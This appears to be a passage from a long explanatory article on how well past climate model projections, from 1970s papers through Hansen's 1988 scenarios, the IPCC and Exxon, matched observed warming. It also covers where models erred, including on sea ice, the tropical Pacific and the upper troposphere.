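If people who read the false story moved their beliefs less towards the new projection than people who read nothing, the story would be causing distrust. The corrected group would show whether correcting the history restores belief in the forecast, as fact-checkers hope. Comparing the effects of the false story and Maslowski's forecast would show whether an imaginary failure lowers trust as much as a real one.

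The same study could also test the reverse, whether people's trust affects which predictions they remember. Researchers would measure every participant's trust at the start, show them all the same mix of accurate and failed predictions at the end, and ask a month later which ones they remembered.

Many participants will already have heard the cooling story, which would weaken its effect, so researchers should repeat the test with an unfamiliar story. They would also need roughly 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in perceived expertise as large as the one Gretton and colleagues found, which was about 0.28 standard deviations. If a story about a fifty-year-old prediction has half as much effect, each group would need about 800.

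## How well did past projections of global temperature do?

Most past projections of global temperature were fairly accurate, and of those that weren't, some were too high and others too low. In the most thorough evaluation, 10 of 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 agreed with the later warming within the margin of error, and 14 of 17 gave about the right warming for each unit of forcing. James Hansen's main 1988 projection, which critics often cite, was one of the less accurate. It overstated the warming by about half, largely because he assumed certain greenhouse gases would build up faster than they did.

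### Why a projection is a harder test than a hindcast

Climate modellers often test a model with a hindcast, which is a run over the past century that they compare with thermometer records. A good hindcast is reassuring but isn't very strong evidence, because the modellers knew the right answer while building the model. Basic physics doesn't determine some of the numbers in a model, such as how easily a simulated cloud produces rain, so modellers tune them until the simulated climate looks realistic. If a version of the model got the twentieth century badly wrong, they would probably keep adjusting it.

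One graph shows models from about 2011 closely matching the warming from 1970 to 2020. Lewis (2023), a critic who thinks climate models are too sensitive to greenhouse gases, correctly called this match "perhaps unsurprising", since the modellers had already seen most of that warming. Nobody in 1975, however, could have tuned a model to the temperatures of 1990. If a projection from 1975 turned out to be accurate, the modellers either understood something about the climate or were lucky. Checking many old projections helps to show which.

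### The 17 projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both carbon dioxide and global temperature, with temperatures for at least two dates. They found 11 papers, which contained 14 projections because some papers used several scenarios. From the mid-1990s, most modelling fed into the IPCC's assessments, so they added the main projections from the 1990, 1995 and 2001 assessments. They analysed the 2007 assessment separately because ten years of observations were too few to judge it well.

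This rule made it hard to pick only the successes. For example, it included Rasool and Schneider's 1971 paper, whose projection did badly. But the 17 projections aren't all independent, because five come from two papers by Hansen and his colleagues.

Hausfather and his co-authors were also judging work from their own field. One co-author, Gavin Schmidt, directed the NASA institute where Hansen had run his model. The team published its data and code, so a sceptic can repeat the calculations.

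Each test ran from the year of publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came first. Hausfather and colleagues used five temperature records, from NASA, the US weather agency NOAA, the British Met Office with the University of East Anglia, the research group Berkeley Earth, and the researchers Kevin Cowtan and Robert Way. These records combine air temperature over land with water temperature at sea, whereas the models gave air temperature everywhere. Air over the sea warms slightly faster than the water, which makes the models' warming look about 7% larger than in a like-for-like comparison. The old papers didn't contain the figures needed to correct this, so the comparison slightly overstated the error of any model that projected too much warming.

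### Warming over time and warming per unit of forcing

The simpler of the evaluation's two tests compared each projected rate of warming, in degrees per decade, with the observed rate. This test treated errors in the scenario as errors in the model.

The other test allows for wrong assumptions about emissions by comparing the warming per unit of forcing. Hausfather and colleagues scaled this ratio to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, and called the result the implied transient climate response, or implied TCR:

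implied TCR = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing from human causes)

If the world warms by 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the implied TCR is 1.85°C. One can calculate the implied TCR for a projection and for the real world, then compare the two. Nobody knows the real forcing exactly, mainly because the cooling effect of aerosols is uncertain, so the evaluation used 1,000 estimates of the forcing. Combining these with the five temperature records gave 5,000 estimates of the real-world implied TCR.

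Hausfather and colleagues called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. They also gave each projection a skill score, which for a single trend works out as:

skill score = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of assuming no change)

Suppose the world warms by 0.20°C per decade and a model projected 0.25°C. The model is wrong by 0.05°C and an assumption of no change is wrong by 0.20°C, so the score is 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75. A projection of 0.15°C would get the same score. A projection of 0.40°C would score zero, because its error is as large as the error from assuming no change.

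### The results

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming over time, while four projected too much warming and three too little. Fourteen were consistent with observations on implied transient climate response (TCR). The average skill score was 0.69 on both tests. The table gives the scores for 12 of the projections.

| Projection | Period tested | Score, warming over time | Score, implied TCR | Consistent on |
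|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.84 | 0.51 | Both |
| Mitchell 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 | Warming over time |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 | Neither |
| Sawyer 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Both |
| Broecker 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 | Both |
| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | 1981–2017 | 0.76 | 0.82 | Implied TCR |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 | Implied TCR |
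| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 | Implied TCR |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 | Neither |
| IPCC 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 | Both |
| IPCC 1995 | 1995–2017 | 0.73 | 0.66 | Both |
| IPCC 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 | Both |

Rasool and Schneider's projection had the lowest score for warming over time, at 0.19. It projected warming at about a fifth of the rate that followed, although people remember the paper for its ice age. In a blog post about the results, *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, Gavin Schmidt (2019) attributed the model's low sensitivity mainly to two omissions. It didn't let the upper atmosphere adjust to the extra carbon dioxide, and it left out the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider's 1981 projection with Starley Thompson, made after he had corrected the model, scored 0.76.

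Allowing for forcing in the second test raised the scores of eight of the 17 projections, lowered those of another eight and left Sawyer's unchanged, so the test wasn't just a way of excusing failures. Five more projections became consistent with observations, and one, Mitchell's, no longer was.

Which test matters more depends on the purpose. Warming over time is the right test for a city engineer who in 1988 planned for the temperatures in Hansen's Scenario B. Those temperatures were too high, and knowing that methane was the reason wouldn't have helped her. Implied TCR is the better test of whether modellers understand how the climate responds to greenhouse gases.

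### Right for the wrong reasons

Some early projections gave the right temperature because two mistakes cancelled out. Most of the 1970s models assumed that greenhouse gases would warm the air at once, without the delay caused by the oceans absorbing heat, so they projected too much warming for a given forcing. But the same models left out methane and every other greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so their total forcing was too low.

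Mitchell's projection is the clearest case of errors offsetting each other. It scored 0.91 on warming over time but only 0.41 on implied TCR, because it overestimated the climate's sensitivity and underestimated the forcing. Schmidt also called the accuracy of John Sawyer's 1972 projection "somewhat fortuitous", although it scored 0.83 on both tests.

Wallace Broecker's 1975 paper scored 0.85 on warming over time, but in 2017 he published an article about it called "When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons". He had assumed that a natural cooling cycle was hiding the effect of carbon dioxide and would soon end. He inferred the cycle from a single Greenland ice core, and other cores didn't show it.

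The temperature scores of the 1970s models make them look better than they were. Their implied transient climate response (TCR) was mostly at the high end of the range consistent with observations, which gives some support to critics who say that modellers exaggerated the climate's sensitivity. But all seven projections from that decade correctly showed warming, at a time when scientists thought the world had been cooling for 30 years.

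### Hansen's 1988 projections

In 1988 Hansen and his colleagues ran a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere under three scenarios. In Scenario A, emissions grew faster and faster, and the team wrote that it "must eventually be on the high side of reality". Scenario C assumed drastic emissions cuts, with almost constant forcing after 2000. Scenario B fell between them, and the team called it "perhaps the most plausible of the three". Hansen presented the results to the US Senate that June, which made them famous.

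Scenario B overstated the warming from 1988 to 2017 by about 54%. An assumption of no change would have missed all of the observed warming, so the skill score should be roughly 1 − 0.54, or 0.46. The published score, the median of several comparisons, is 0.48.

Forcing in Scenario B grew about 27% faster than it did in reality. Hansen had carbon dioxide nearly right, but he overestimated methane and halocarbons, a group of gases that includes some that damage the ozone layer. If warming is proportional to forcing, the model gave about 21% too much warming for the forcing it received (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21). That gives a score of 0.79, the same as the published one. The error is within the uncertainty of the observations, so Scenario B passes the second test.

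Hansen's projection passed, but it was still off by 21%. Some of that error was probably a real mistake about the climate, because his model warmed by 4.2°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide once the oceans had finished warming, whereas the IPCC's best estimate is now 3°C.

Dividing warming by forcing is also a rough correction. Forcing in Scenario A grew 97% too fast, but its score of 0.38 implies that it overstated warming by only about 62%. Dividing 1.62 by 1.97 gives 0.82, so after the correction the same model seems to warm 18% too little, because the oceans lag further behind when forcing rises quickly. In Scenario C, forcing stopped rising after 2000 while temperature continued to catch up, which makes the implied TCR far too high. The correction works best when a scenario is close to what happened, as Scenario B was.

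### How critics used Scenario A

In July 1998 Patrick Michaels, who later told the cooling story in *Meltdown*, testified to a committee of the House of Representatives. He said that Hansen's model had predicted 0.45°C of warming between 1988 and 1997, and that the world had warmed by only 0.11°C. The 0.45°C figure came from Scenario A. Michaels left Scenarios B and C off the graph he showed, so the committee couldn't see that Hansen had given a range or that Hansen thought B more plausible.

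Scenario A was also a poor choice because, unlike Scenarios B and C, it didn't include a volcanic eruption in the 1990s. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991 and cooled the world for a couple of years. Ten years is also a short test, since a single eruption or a warm spell in the Pacific can change the trend a lot.

Michael Crichton repeated the claim in his novel *State of Fear* (2004). A character says that Hansen predicted a rise of 0.35°C over ten years, that the actual rise was 0.11°C, and that Hansen was therefore wrong by 300%. Even with those numbers, the overestimate is about 220%.

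Hansen was partly responsible for the confusion. In his Senate testimony he called Scenario A "business as usual", so a senator could reasonably have taken it for the forecast. The same phrase later misled people about RCP8.5.

Roger Pielke Jr., the political scientist who criticised the use of RCP8.5, thinks it is "completely irrelevant" which scenario Hansen preferred. In a 2008 comment, which he reposted under Schmidt's article in 2019, he argued for judging the model on the scenario closest to what happened. This is the right method, and it rules out Scenario A, whose forcing grew almost twice as fast as the real forcing. Hansen's projection was still wrong when judged this way, and Pielke was justified in saying that the evaluation confirmed that "the Hansen forecasts ran hot".

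Michaels was more careful by 2018, when he and the meteorologist Ryan Maue described all three scenarios in a Wall Street Journal article for the thirtieth anniversary of Hansen's testimony. They argued that temperatures were following Scenario C, in which the world capped its emissions in 2000. Some evidence supported this, since Scenario C scored 0.66 on warming over time through 2017 and Scenario B scored 0.48. But to make their case, they set aside the warmth of the 2015–16 El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature for a year or so.

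The match with Scenario C has since got worse. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* gives trends from 1984 through 2025. The world warmed by 0.23°C per decade, compared with 0.35°C in Scenario A, 0.29°C in B and 0.15°C in C. Scenario B is now the closest of the three, though its warming rate is about a quarter too high. This period starts four years earlier than the one in the 2020 evaluation, so not all of the drop in Scenario B's error from 54% comes from the recent warm years.

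### The IPCC's 1990 projection

The IPCC's first assessment gave a best estimate of 1.1°C of warming between 1990 and 2030 under its business-as-usual scenario. In 2012 David Frame and Dáithí Stone checked the estimate against warming up to 2010, the halfway point. The Conversation's *20 years on climate change projections have come true* reports that the estimate implied about 0.55°C by then, while the world had warmed by about 0.39°C.

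The headline overstated the projection's accuracy, because 0.55°C is about 40% too high. Scientists who commented on the result attributed the gap to natural variation. Hausfather and colleagues later found that forcing in the 1990 projection grew 55% faster than in reality, which suggests another cause. After they allowed for this, the projection's score rose from 0.63 to 0.86, one of the highest in the evaluation.

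Frame and Stone wrote that "we cannot know for certain" whether the prediction was accurate for the right reasons. The IPCC had not foreseen the fall of the Soviet Union, the Pinatubo eruption or the rise of Chinese industry. Stone explained in an article on Fox News that these surprises mattered so little because the prediction "basically depended on how much carbon dioxide was already in the atmosphere". A few years of unexpected emissions don't change that total by much.

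The IPCC's 1990 estimate of 1.1°C of warming between 1990 and 2030 works out at 0.275°C per decade, which was too fast for the first twenty years. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*, human-caused warming has since sped up to about 0.27°C per decade. Total warming by 2030 will still probably fall short of the estimate, because the rate would have to be well above the IPCC's to make up for the slower warming earlier.

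### Exxon's projections

The oil company Exxon did its own climate research from the late 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by the company's scientists in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They found 16 temperature projections dated between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with academic colleagues, and the other four came from outside research that the scientists had reported.

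Supran and colleagues used the same two tests as the 2020 evaluation, with observations through 2019:

| | Exxon's 16 projections | The 2020 evaluation's 17 projections |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent on warming over time | 10 | 10 |
| Consistent on implied TCR | 12 | 14 |
| Average score, warming over time | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average score, implied TCR | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The models that Exxon's scientists ran themselves did slightly better, with average scores of 0.72 and 0.75 on the two tests. The best projection, from 1985, scored 0.99 on warming over time. The worst, which an Exxon scientist took from outside research in 1977, scored below zero on both tests, so assuming no warming would have been more accurate.

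These results are less independent of the 2020 evaluation than they look, because they rely on the same method and two of the projections appear in both studies. Supran and Oreskes have also supported campaigns against fossil fuel companies and advised in some lawsuits against them. But the projections are useful evidence against the common suspicion that scientists exaggerate warming to attract grants or attention. An oil company had no such motive, and its scientists projected average warming of 0.20°C per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in academic and government models.

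Exxon's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age. In 1977 one of them showed the company's management committee a graph of a "super-interglacial", a period warmer than any in the previous 150,000 years. Twenty years later Lee Raymond, an oil executive who later led ExxonMobil, questioned whether the world was warming. He said some of "today's prophets of doom" had predicted a new ice age in the 1970s.

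### How impressive are these scores?

A projection can be "consistent with observations" without being very accurate. Less certain forcing or a shorter period widens the interval and makes the test easier to pass. The interval for the IPCC's 2001 score on implied TCR runs from −0.13 to 0.98, so the projection may have done worse than an assumption of no change. Schneider and Thompson's 1981 projection scored 0.76 but failed the test of warming over time, while the IPCC's 1990 projection scored 0.63 and passed. One of Exxon's projections, from 1982, scored 0.82 and narrowly failed. Supran and colleagues point out that it had no error bars, which made the test harder to pass.

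Pielke made a related complaint in his 2008 comment, where he found it laughable that Schmidt considered Hansen's projection and four successive IPCC projections all to be right when they disagreed with one another. Several different projections can all be consistent with the same observations if their intervals are wide enough, so calling a projection "consistent" is a weaker claim than calling it "right". The skill scores are more informative because they show how far off each projection was. An average score of 0.69 means a typical error of about 30% of the observed warming.

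"No change" may also seem too easy a baseline to beat. Extending the recent trend, without using any physics, would be a tougher baseline, but neither evaluation tried it. It would have made little difference for the 1970s projections, because the recent trend was then a slight cooling and extending it would have scored below zero. The seven projections from that decade averaged 0.72 on warming over time, even with Rasool and Schneider's included.

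By the 1990s a trend forecast was a more serious competitor, and the British writer Matt Ridley came close to making one in 1993. *Lessons From Past Predictions* (dana1981, 2013) quotes him as saying that scientists had settled on about a degree of warming per century, "little more than has taken place in the past century". Scientists had not settled on that figure, but it is a useful benchmark. It equals 0.1°C per decade, a little under half of the warming that followed, so it scores between 0.4 and 0.5 on warming over time, level with Hansen's Scenario B. The other projections from the 1990s did better, with 0.71 for Manabe and Stouffer's from 1993 and 0.73 for the IPCC's from 1995.

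Simply extending the post-1970 trend from 2001 onwards would also have predicted temperatures well, because warming continued at a similar rate. The IPCC's score of 0.81 for that period is therefore only modest evidence that the models were needed. The early projections are better evidence, because they predicted a change that the temperature record didn't yet show.

### The record warmth since 2023

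The 2020 evaluation covered temperatures only up to 2017, and the years since have been much hotter. The average temperature in 2024 was about 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels and about a quarter of a degree above the 2016 record. It fell to 1.39°C above pre-industrial levels in 2025. Critics of the models accept that the world has warmed. *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025* (Spencer, 2026), a regular update by a sceptical climatologist, gives a trend of 0.205°C per decade in two of the main records.

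In The Climate Brink's *Comparing climate models with observations*, Hausfather compared the last three generations of models with temperatures through most of 2025:

| Models run in about | Real forcing used until | Warming since 1970, compared with observations | Warming in recent years, compared with observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2000 | About right | Too slow |
| 2011 | 2005 | About 10% too fast | Too slow |
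| 2020 | 2014 | About 23% too fast | Slightly too slow |

Most of the period since 1970 is a hindcast for all three generations of models, so Lewis's objection applies to that column. The last column is closer to a real test, at least for the two older generations, and in it the models projected too little warming. The newest models warm too quickly over the longer period because some of them are much more sensitive to carbon dioxide than other evidence suggests. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC made its own, lower projection instead of simply averaging them.

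Over the past 15 years the world warmed by about 0.4°C per decade. Between 1998 and 2012, when warming seemed to slow down, many critics said that the models had failed. Observations are now further above the 2011 models than they were below them in 2012. Part of the steep trend is probably natural, because the 15 years began with a strong La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and came close to ending with an El Niño. Hausfather thinks it is too early to tell how much is natural, and he doesn't conclude that the models are broken.

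Scientists disagree about how surprising the recent heat was. Schmidt and Hausfather's 2024 opinion piece in the New York Times was headlined "We Study Climate Change. We Can't Explain What We're Seeing." Jens Terhaar and colleagues estimated that the jump in sea surface temperature in 2023–24 was a one-in-512-year event. *2024 global temperature record is consistent with model-predicted warming* (Mann, Steinman and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of 2024's global temperature at about 12%, or one year in eight.

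One estimate is for a sudden jump in ocean temperature, and the other is for a single year's temperature over land and sea. Mann and colleagues took the average warming in the latest models, rescaled it to fit the temperature record up to 2022, and added 40,000 simulated sequences of natural variation. In about 4% to 19% of the simulations, depending on the temperature record and the models, 2024 was at least as hot as it really was. Because they rescaled the models first, the result shows that 2024 fits the warming up to 2022 plus ordinary variation, but not that the models' original amount of warming was right.

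The next few years should help to show how much of the recent warming will last. In July, *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) reported that one of the fastest-growing El Niños in the modern record was raising the chance that 2026 would be the hottest year yet. If temperatures fall back towards the older models' range after the El Niño fades, natural variation will have caused much of the gap. If they don't, the older models will have underestimated the warming, whereas critics have accused them since 1998 of overestimating it.

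## Where have climate projections been less accurate?

Climate projections have been less accurate for ice, tropical sea temperatures, the tropical upper air and regional climates than for average global temperature. Some errors exaggerated climate change and others understated it. For example, models have produced too much warming in the tropical upper air, while the IPCC's projections from the 1990s included too little ice sheet melting.

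Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, reviewed how well models reproduce the trends of recent decades. They rated 27 features of the climate and counted ten as successes. In seven more, the models got the direction of the trend right but its size wrong. Six were discrepancies between models and observations, and four were too uncertain to judge. They chose these features as examples and relied partly on expert judgement, so ten out of 27 shouldn't be read as the models' overall success rate.

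Climate modellers mostly use hindcasts when they compare models with observations. Because they already know the answer to a hindcast, a bad one is a fairly serious sign that something is wrong. The fault may lie in the model's physics, the forcing that modellers fed in, or the measurements. Chance also plays a part, because modellers can run a model many times and get a range of histories, while the real world has only one, which may be unusual.

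### Sea level

In its 1995 assessment, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years. It rose by 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, which summarises a 2025 paper by Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues.

The IPCC's mid-1990s projection of total sea-level rise was only about 1 centimetre too low, but it underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. The panel must therefore have overestimated the other contributions by roughly 1 centimetre. Scientists then knew little about how warm seawater can destabilise Antarctic ice from below, and Greenland's ice has since flowed into the ocean faster than they foresaw. "Spot on" is therefore a fair description of the projected total, but not of the ice-sheet estimate. The ice sheets could contribute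 much more during the rest of the century, and other errors may not offset a mistake in projecting their contribution again.

Other assessments were less accurate. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) report in *Climate change prediction* that the IPCC's 2001 assessment projected sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, while the actual rate from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres. They also cite Roger Pielke Jr., who found in a 2008 comparison that the sea had risen faster than the 1995 and 2001 assessments projected but more slowly than the middle projection from 1990.

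Local sea-level projections are harder, because the sea doesn't rise evenly. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, found that once most of the natural variation was filtered out, the two agreed within the 90% confidence interval over 96% of the ocean's area. This is encouraging, though wide intervals make agreement easier. There has also been little time to test the newest projections. Wang, Church and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations*, could test the IPCC's 2013 and 2019 projections only against observations from 2007 to 2018.

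### Sea ice at the two poles

In September 2007 the Arctic's summer ice shrank much faster than in any of the models used for that year's IPCC assessment, and it reached another record low in 2012. During the same period, a few prominent scientists overestimated the loss, expecting an ice-free summer by about 2013 or 2016.

Natural variation probably added to the ice loss in those years, and the lack of a significant trend since 2007 fits that explanation. But the models may also be flawed. Simpson and colleagues cite Rosenblum and Eisenman, who found that models from about 2011 lost ice as fast as the real Arctic only in runs where the whole globe warmed too much. This suggests that the models lost too little ice for each degree of warming.

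Around Antarctica the models erred in the other direction. Most runs show sea ice shrinking and the Southern Ocean warming from 1979 onwards. The ocean surface actually cooled slightly, and the ice spread slightly until recent years, when it suddenly contracted. Anyone who said in 2014 that the models had Antarctic sea ice wrong was correct. The recent contraction doesn't change that, because the models had the wrong trend for decades before it.

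### The tropical Pacific

Simpson and colleagues consider the tropical Pacific the most prominent mismatch between models and observations. In most model runs, the eastern side warms faster than the western side, so the temperature difference between them shrinks, but in the real ocean it has grown. Of 495 simulations, only one had a trend as large as the average estimate from observations, and only 20 reached the lowest estimate. Natural swings in the Pacific are large, but they seem unlikely to explain the mismatch on their own.

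Researchers haven't settled the cause. The models misrepresent the region's average conditions, which could distort its simulated response to greenhouse gases. The Southern Ocean may also be involved. When modellers cooled it in simulations, the South Pacific cooled at lower latitudes too, so an error near Antarctica could spread towards the equator.

Model runs in which the eastern tropical Pacific warms more tend to have more global warming, so overestimating the warming there is probably one reason the models warm too fast overall. But since 1979 the world has warmed more than the models would predict for such a small rise in the eastern Pacific. Correcting only the Pacific might therefore make the models warm the globe too slowly.

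### The air above the tropics

The troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere, up to about 17 kilometres deep in the tropics. Models produce more warming high in the tropical troposphere than at the surface, because rising moist air releases heat as its water vapour condenses.

McKitrick and Christy (2020), in *Pervasive Warming Bias in CMIP6 Tropospheric Layers*, compared 38 of the newest climate models with satellites, weather balloons and reanalyses, which are reconstructions that combine measurements with a weather model. From 1979 to 2014, all 38 models overestimated warming in the lower and middle troposphere, both in the tropics and worldwide, and most of the differences were statistically significant. McKitrick and Christy concluded that models would need a lower climate sensitivity to match the observations, meaning less eventual warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

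Both men are long-standing critics of mainstream climate science, but a team led by Mitchell (2020) found much the same problem in the tropics over the same years. According to McKitrick (2020), neither team knew of the other's work until both had finished. The IPCC's 2021 assessment also concluded, with "medium confidence", that models overestimated warming in the upper tropical troposphere by at least 0.1°C per decade.

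So the dispute is mainly about why the models are wrong. Simpson and colleagues agree that some models are probably too sensitive, but they also list natural variation, errors in the forcing and the measurements, and the models' mistaken pattern of sea temperatures as possible causes. The sea heats the air above it, so a model that warms the tropical Pacific too much will probably warm the upper air too much, and the two mismatches shouldn't count as independent failures. This link also makes it risky to infer climate sensitivity directly from the upper-air record, as McKitrick and Christy did.

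Revisions to temperature records have both narrowed and widened the gap between climate models and observations. Early satellite and balloon records showed little warming, and the gap shrank as researchers improved those records. More recently, the US weather agency NOAA revised the satellite record that had shown the most warming and greatly reduced its trend, which widened the gap again.

### The slowdown from 1998 to 2012

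In 2013 three mainstream climate scientists, John Fyfe, Nathan Gillett and Francis Zwiers, published a comparison of 117 runs from 37 climate models with the British surface temperature record. The models had overestimated recent warming by a large margin. From 1998 to 2012 the world warmed by 0.05°C per decade, while the models simulated an average of 0.21°C. Over the twenty years to 2012, the observed rate was 0.14°C per decade and the simulated rate was 0.30°C.

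Later work found several causes. *Tropospheric Warming Over The Past Two Decades* lists the reasons why warming in the troposphere was slower in the twenty years from 1997:

- The period began with the great El Niño of 1997–98, which made the starting point unusually hot.
- The Pacific shifted from a warm phase to a cool one in the late 1990s.
- A series of moderate volcanic eruptions cooled the Earth.
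- The sun went through a long, weak minimum.
- Sulphate pollution, which reflects sunlight, increased.

The Pacific seems to have contributed most to the slowdown in warming. Yu Kosaka and Shang-Ping Xie reported in 2013 that a model reproduced the slowdown once they made the model follow the observed temperatures of the eastern tropical Pacific. Part of the apparent slowdown came from gaps in the British temperature record's coverage of the Arctic, which was warming quickly. Kevin Cowtan and Robert Way found a faster global trend when they filled those gaps.

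Critics were right that the models had warmed too fast over those years, but wrong to conclude that global warming had ended. Lewandowsky and Oreskes (2016) wrote that contrarians had been making that claim for nearly a decade. Even the reduced warming of the troposphere from 1997 to 2016 was more than natural variability alone would be likely to produce.

The Climate Brink treats 15 years as the shortest reasonable period for looking at trends. The slowdown and the very fast warming from 2011 to 2025 each lasted exactly that long. Anyone who thinks the slowdown was too short to refute the models should be equally careful about using the recent warming to show that the models predict too little warming.

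### Models that run hot

The climate sensitivity of the newest models ranges from 1.8 to 5.7°C, whereas the IPCC's 2021 assessment considers 2.5 to 4°C likely.

The panel's earlier reports had mostly treated each model as equally credible. In 2021, when it projected global temperature, it compared the models' past warming with observations and gave less weight to models that had warmed too much. It combined these results with its own estimate of climate sensitivity, based largely on other evidence, including measurements and ancient climates. But researchers who average all the models to study floods or harvests still get the higher, uncorrected warming. Hausfather and several colleagues warned about this in *Nature* in 2022.

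Scientists now disagree about how many models to distrust. Nicola Scafetta, who thinks the climate's sensitivity is low, sorted 38 models into three groups by sensitivity and compared their warming with a reanalysis. The group with sensitivities up to 3°C matched the reanalysis, while the groups from 3 to 4.5°C and above 4.5°C both warmed more than it did. Schmidt, Jones and Kennedy criticised the test. Scafetta answered in *Reply to "Comment on 'Advanced Testing of Low, Medium, and High ECS'"* (2023) that he had partly allowed for natural variability by using averages of each model's runs, and that larger tests gave the same result.

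That defence isn't very convincing. Averaging a model's runs smooths out natural variation, but the real climate is a single run that includes it, so even a sound model's average can miss the observations by chance. Scafetta's result agrees with the IPCC about the most sensitive models, but it is much weaker evidence against the middle group, which begins at the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C.

### Rainfall and heat in particular places

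Models have done reasonably well on some broad changes in extremes. Heavy downpours have become more intense worldwide, as the models projected, and marine heatwaves have become more likely. Their record is more mixed for individual regions. From 1951 to 2020, the high-altitude winds that carry winter storms towards Europe strengthened more than in any of 303 simulations from 44 models, according to Blackport and Fyfe's *Climate models fail to capture strengthening wintertime North Atlantic jet*. The table lists this result alongside four mismatches from the review by Simpson and colleagues.

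| Feature | In most model runs | In observations | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter winds over the North Atlantic | Hardly any change | Marked strengthening, which affected European rainfall | Unsettled |
| Summer heat in western and central Europe | Less warming and drying | More warming, drying and extreme heat | Changes in winds and weather patterns |
| Hottest days in the US Midwest | More warming | Little warming | Natural variation and more intensive farming |
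| Moisture in the air over dry regions | A clear rise | No rise on average | Unsettled |
| Rainfall contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics | Some increase | A larger increase | Perhaps an error in tropical air circulation |

Researchers don't fully agree on the European case. In slides presented in 2025, Shaw, a lead author of the review, listed the trend in European summer heatwaves among the models' successes, though a model can reproduce one measure of heat and still miss another.

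Some well-known mismatches have disappeared because the problem was in the observations. Scientists once thought that winter cold extremes were increasing in the Northern Hemisphere, contrary to the models. Blackport and others then found that the earlier studies hadn't allowed for changes in where and when people took measurements, and that cold extremes were declining. Early studies also found the tropics widening much faster than in the models, but better data and methods removed most of the difference.

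### The Department of Energy's 2025 report

In March 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, recruited five critics of mainstream climate science to review the subject. They were Christy, McKitrick, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin and Roy Spencer. The department published their report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Christy, Curry and colleagues, 2025), in July. In the preface, they say they chose topics that recent assessments had played down or left out. Spencer was more direct, calling the group the "Red Team" in *Some Thoughts on Our DOE Report Regarding CO2 Impacts* (2025). The report is therefore better read as a case for one side than as an assessment of the whole field.

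Christy and colleagues accept that carbon dioxide warms the climate. Their main claim about models is that they "run hot" at the surface and in the troposphere, and that combining them with implausibly high emissions exaggerates future warming. *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) summarises the response from more than 85 scientists, who wrote over 400 pages of comments in about a month.

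Christy and colleagues are right about surface warming in many of the newest models. But their summary uses the full spread of sensitivities, from 1.8 to 5.7°C, to argue that models offer "little guidance", even though the IPCC had already combined the models with other evidence to reach a narrower range. Dessler and Kopp accuse them of selecting evidence for low sensitivity. They also point out an inconsistency in how Christy and colleagues treat the record heat since 2023 and the fall in the amount of sunlight the Earth reflects. The five discuss both elsewhere, but their case against the models ignores the possibility that clouds are responding to warming by amplifying it, which could mean sensitivity is higher.

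The upper air is their strongest example, since the IPCC largely agrees with them about it. When they extended the comparison to 2024, the observed warming rose slightly, but the models were still too warm. Dessler and Kopp's summary doesn't discuss the upper air.

Another example is the Corn Belt, twelve farming states in the Midwest, where all 36 models simulated too much summer warming between 1973 and 2022. Dessler and Kopp reply that the area covers less than 1% of the planet, and that natural variation and changes in land use have largely offset the greenhouse warming there. Across the Northern Hemisphere, they write, models are as likely to underestimate local warming as to overestimate it. These are good reasons not to judge global warming by the Corn Belt, but they don't help a farmer who needs a projection for Iowa.

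Christy and colleagues' claims about snow and the stratosphere are weaker. One database shows winter snow cover growing in the Northern Hemisphere, while others show it shrinking. Christy and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and call for more work on it, but a few pages later they list "too much snow loss" among the models' errors. They also say the models simulate too much cooling in the stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere. Their evidence comes mostly from the lower stratosphere, where temperatures have been roughly level since the 1990s and the recovery of the ozone layer complicates the trend. According to the IPCC passage they quote, the middle and upper stratosphere have probably cooled since 1980.

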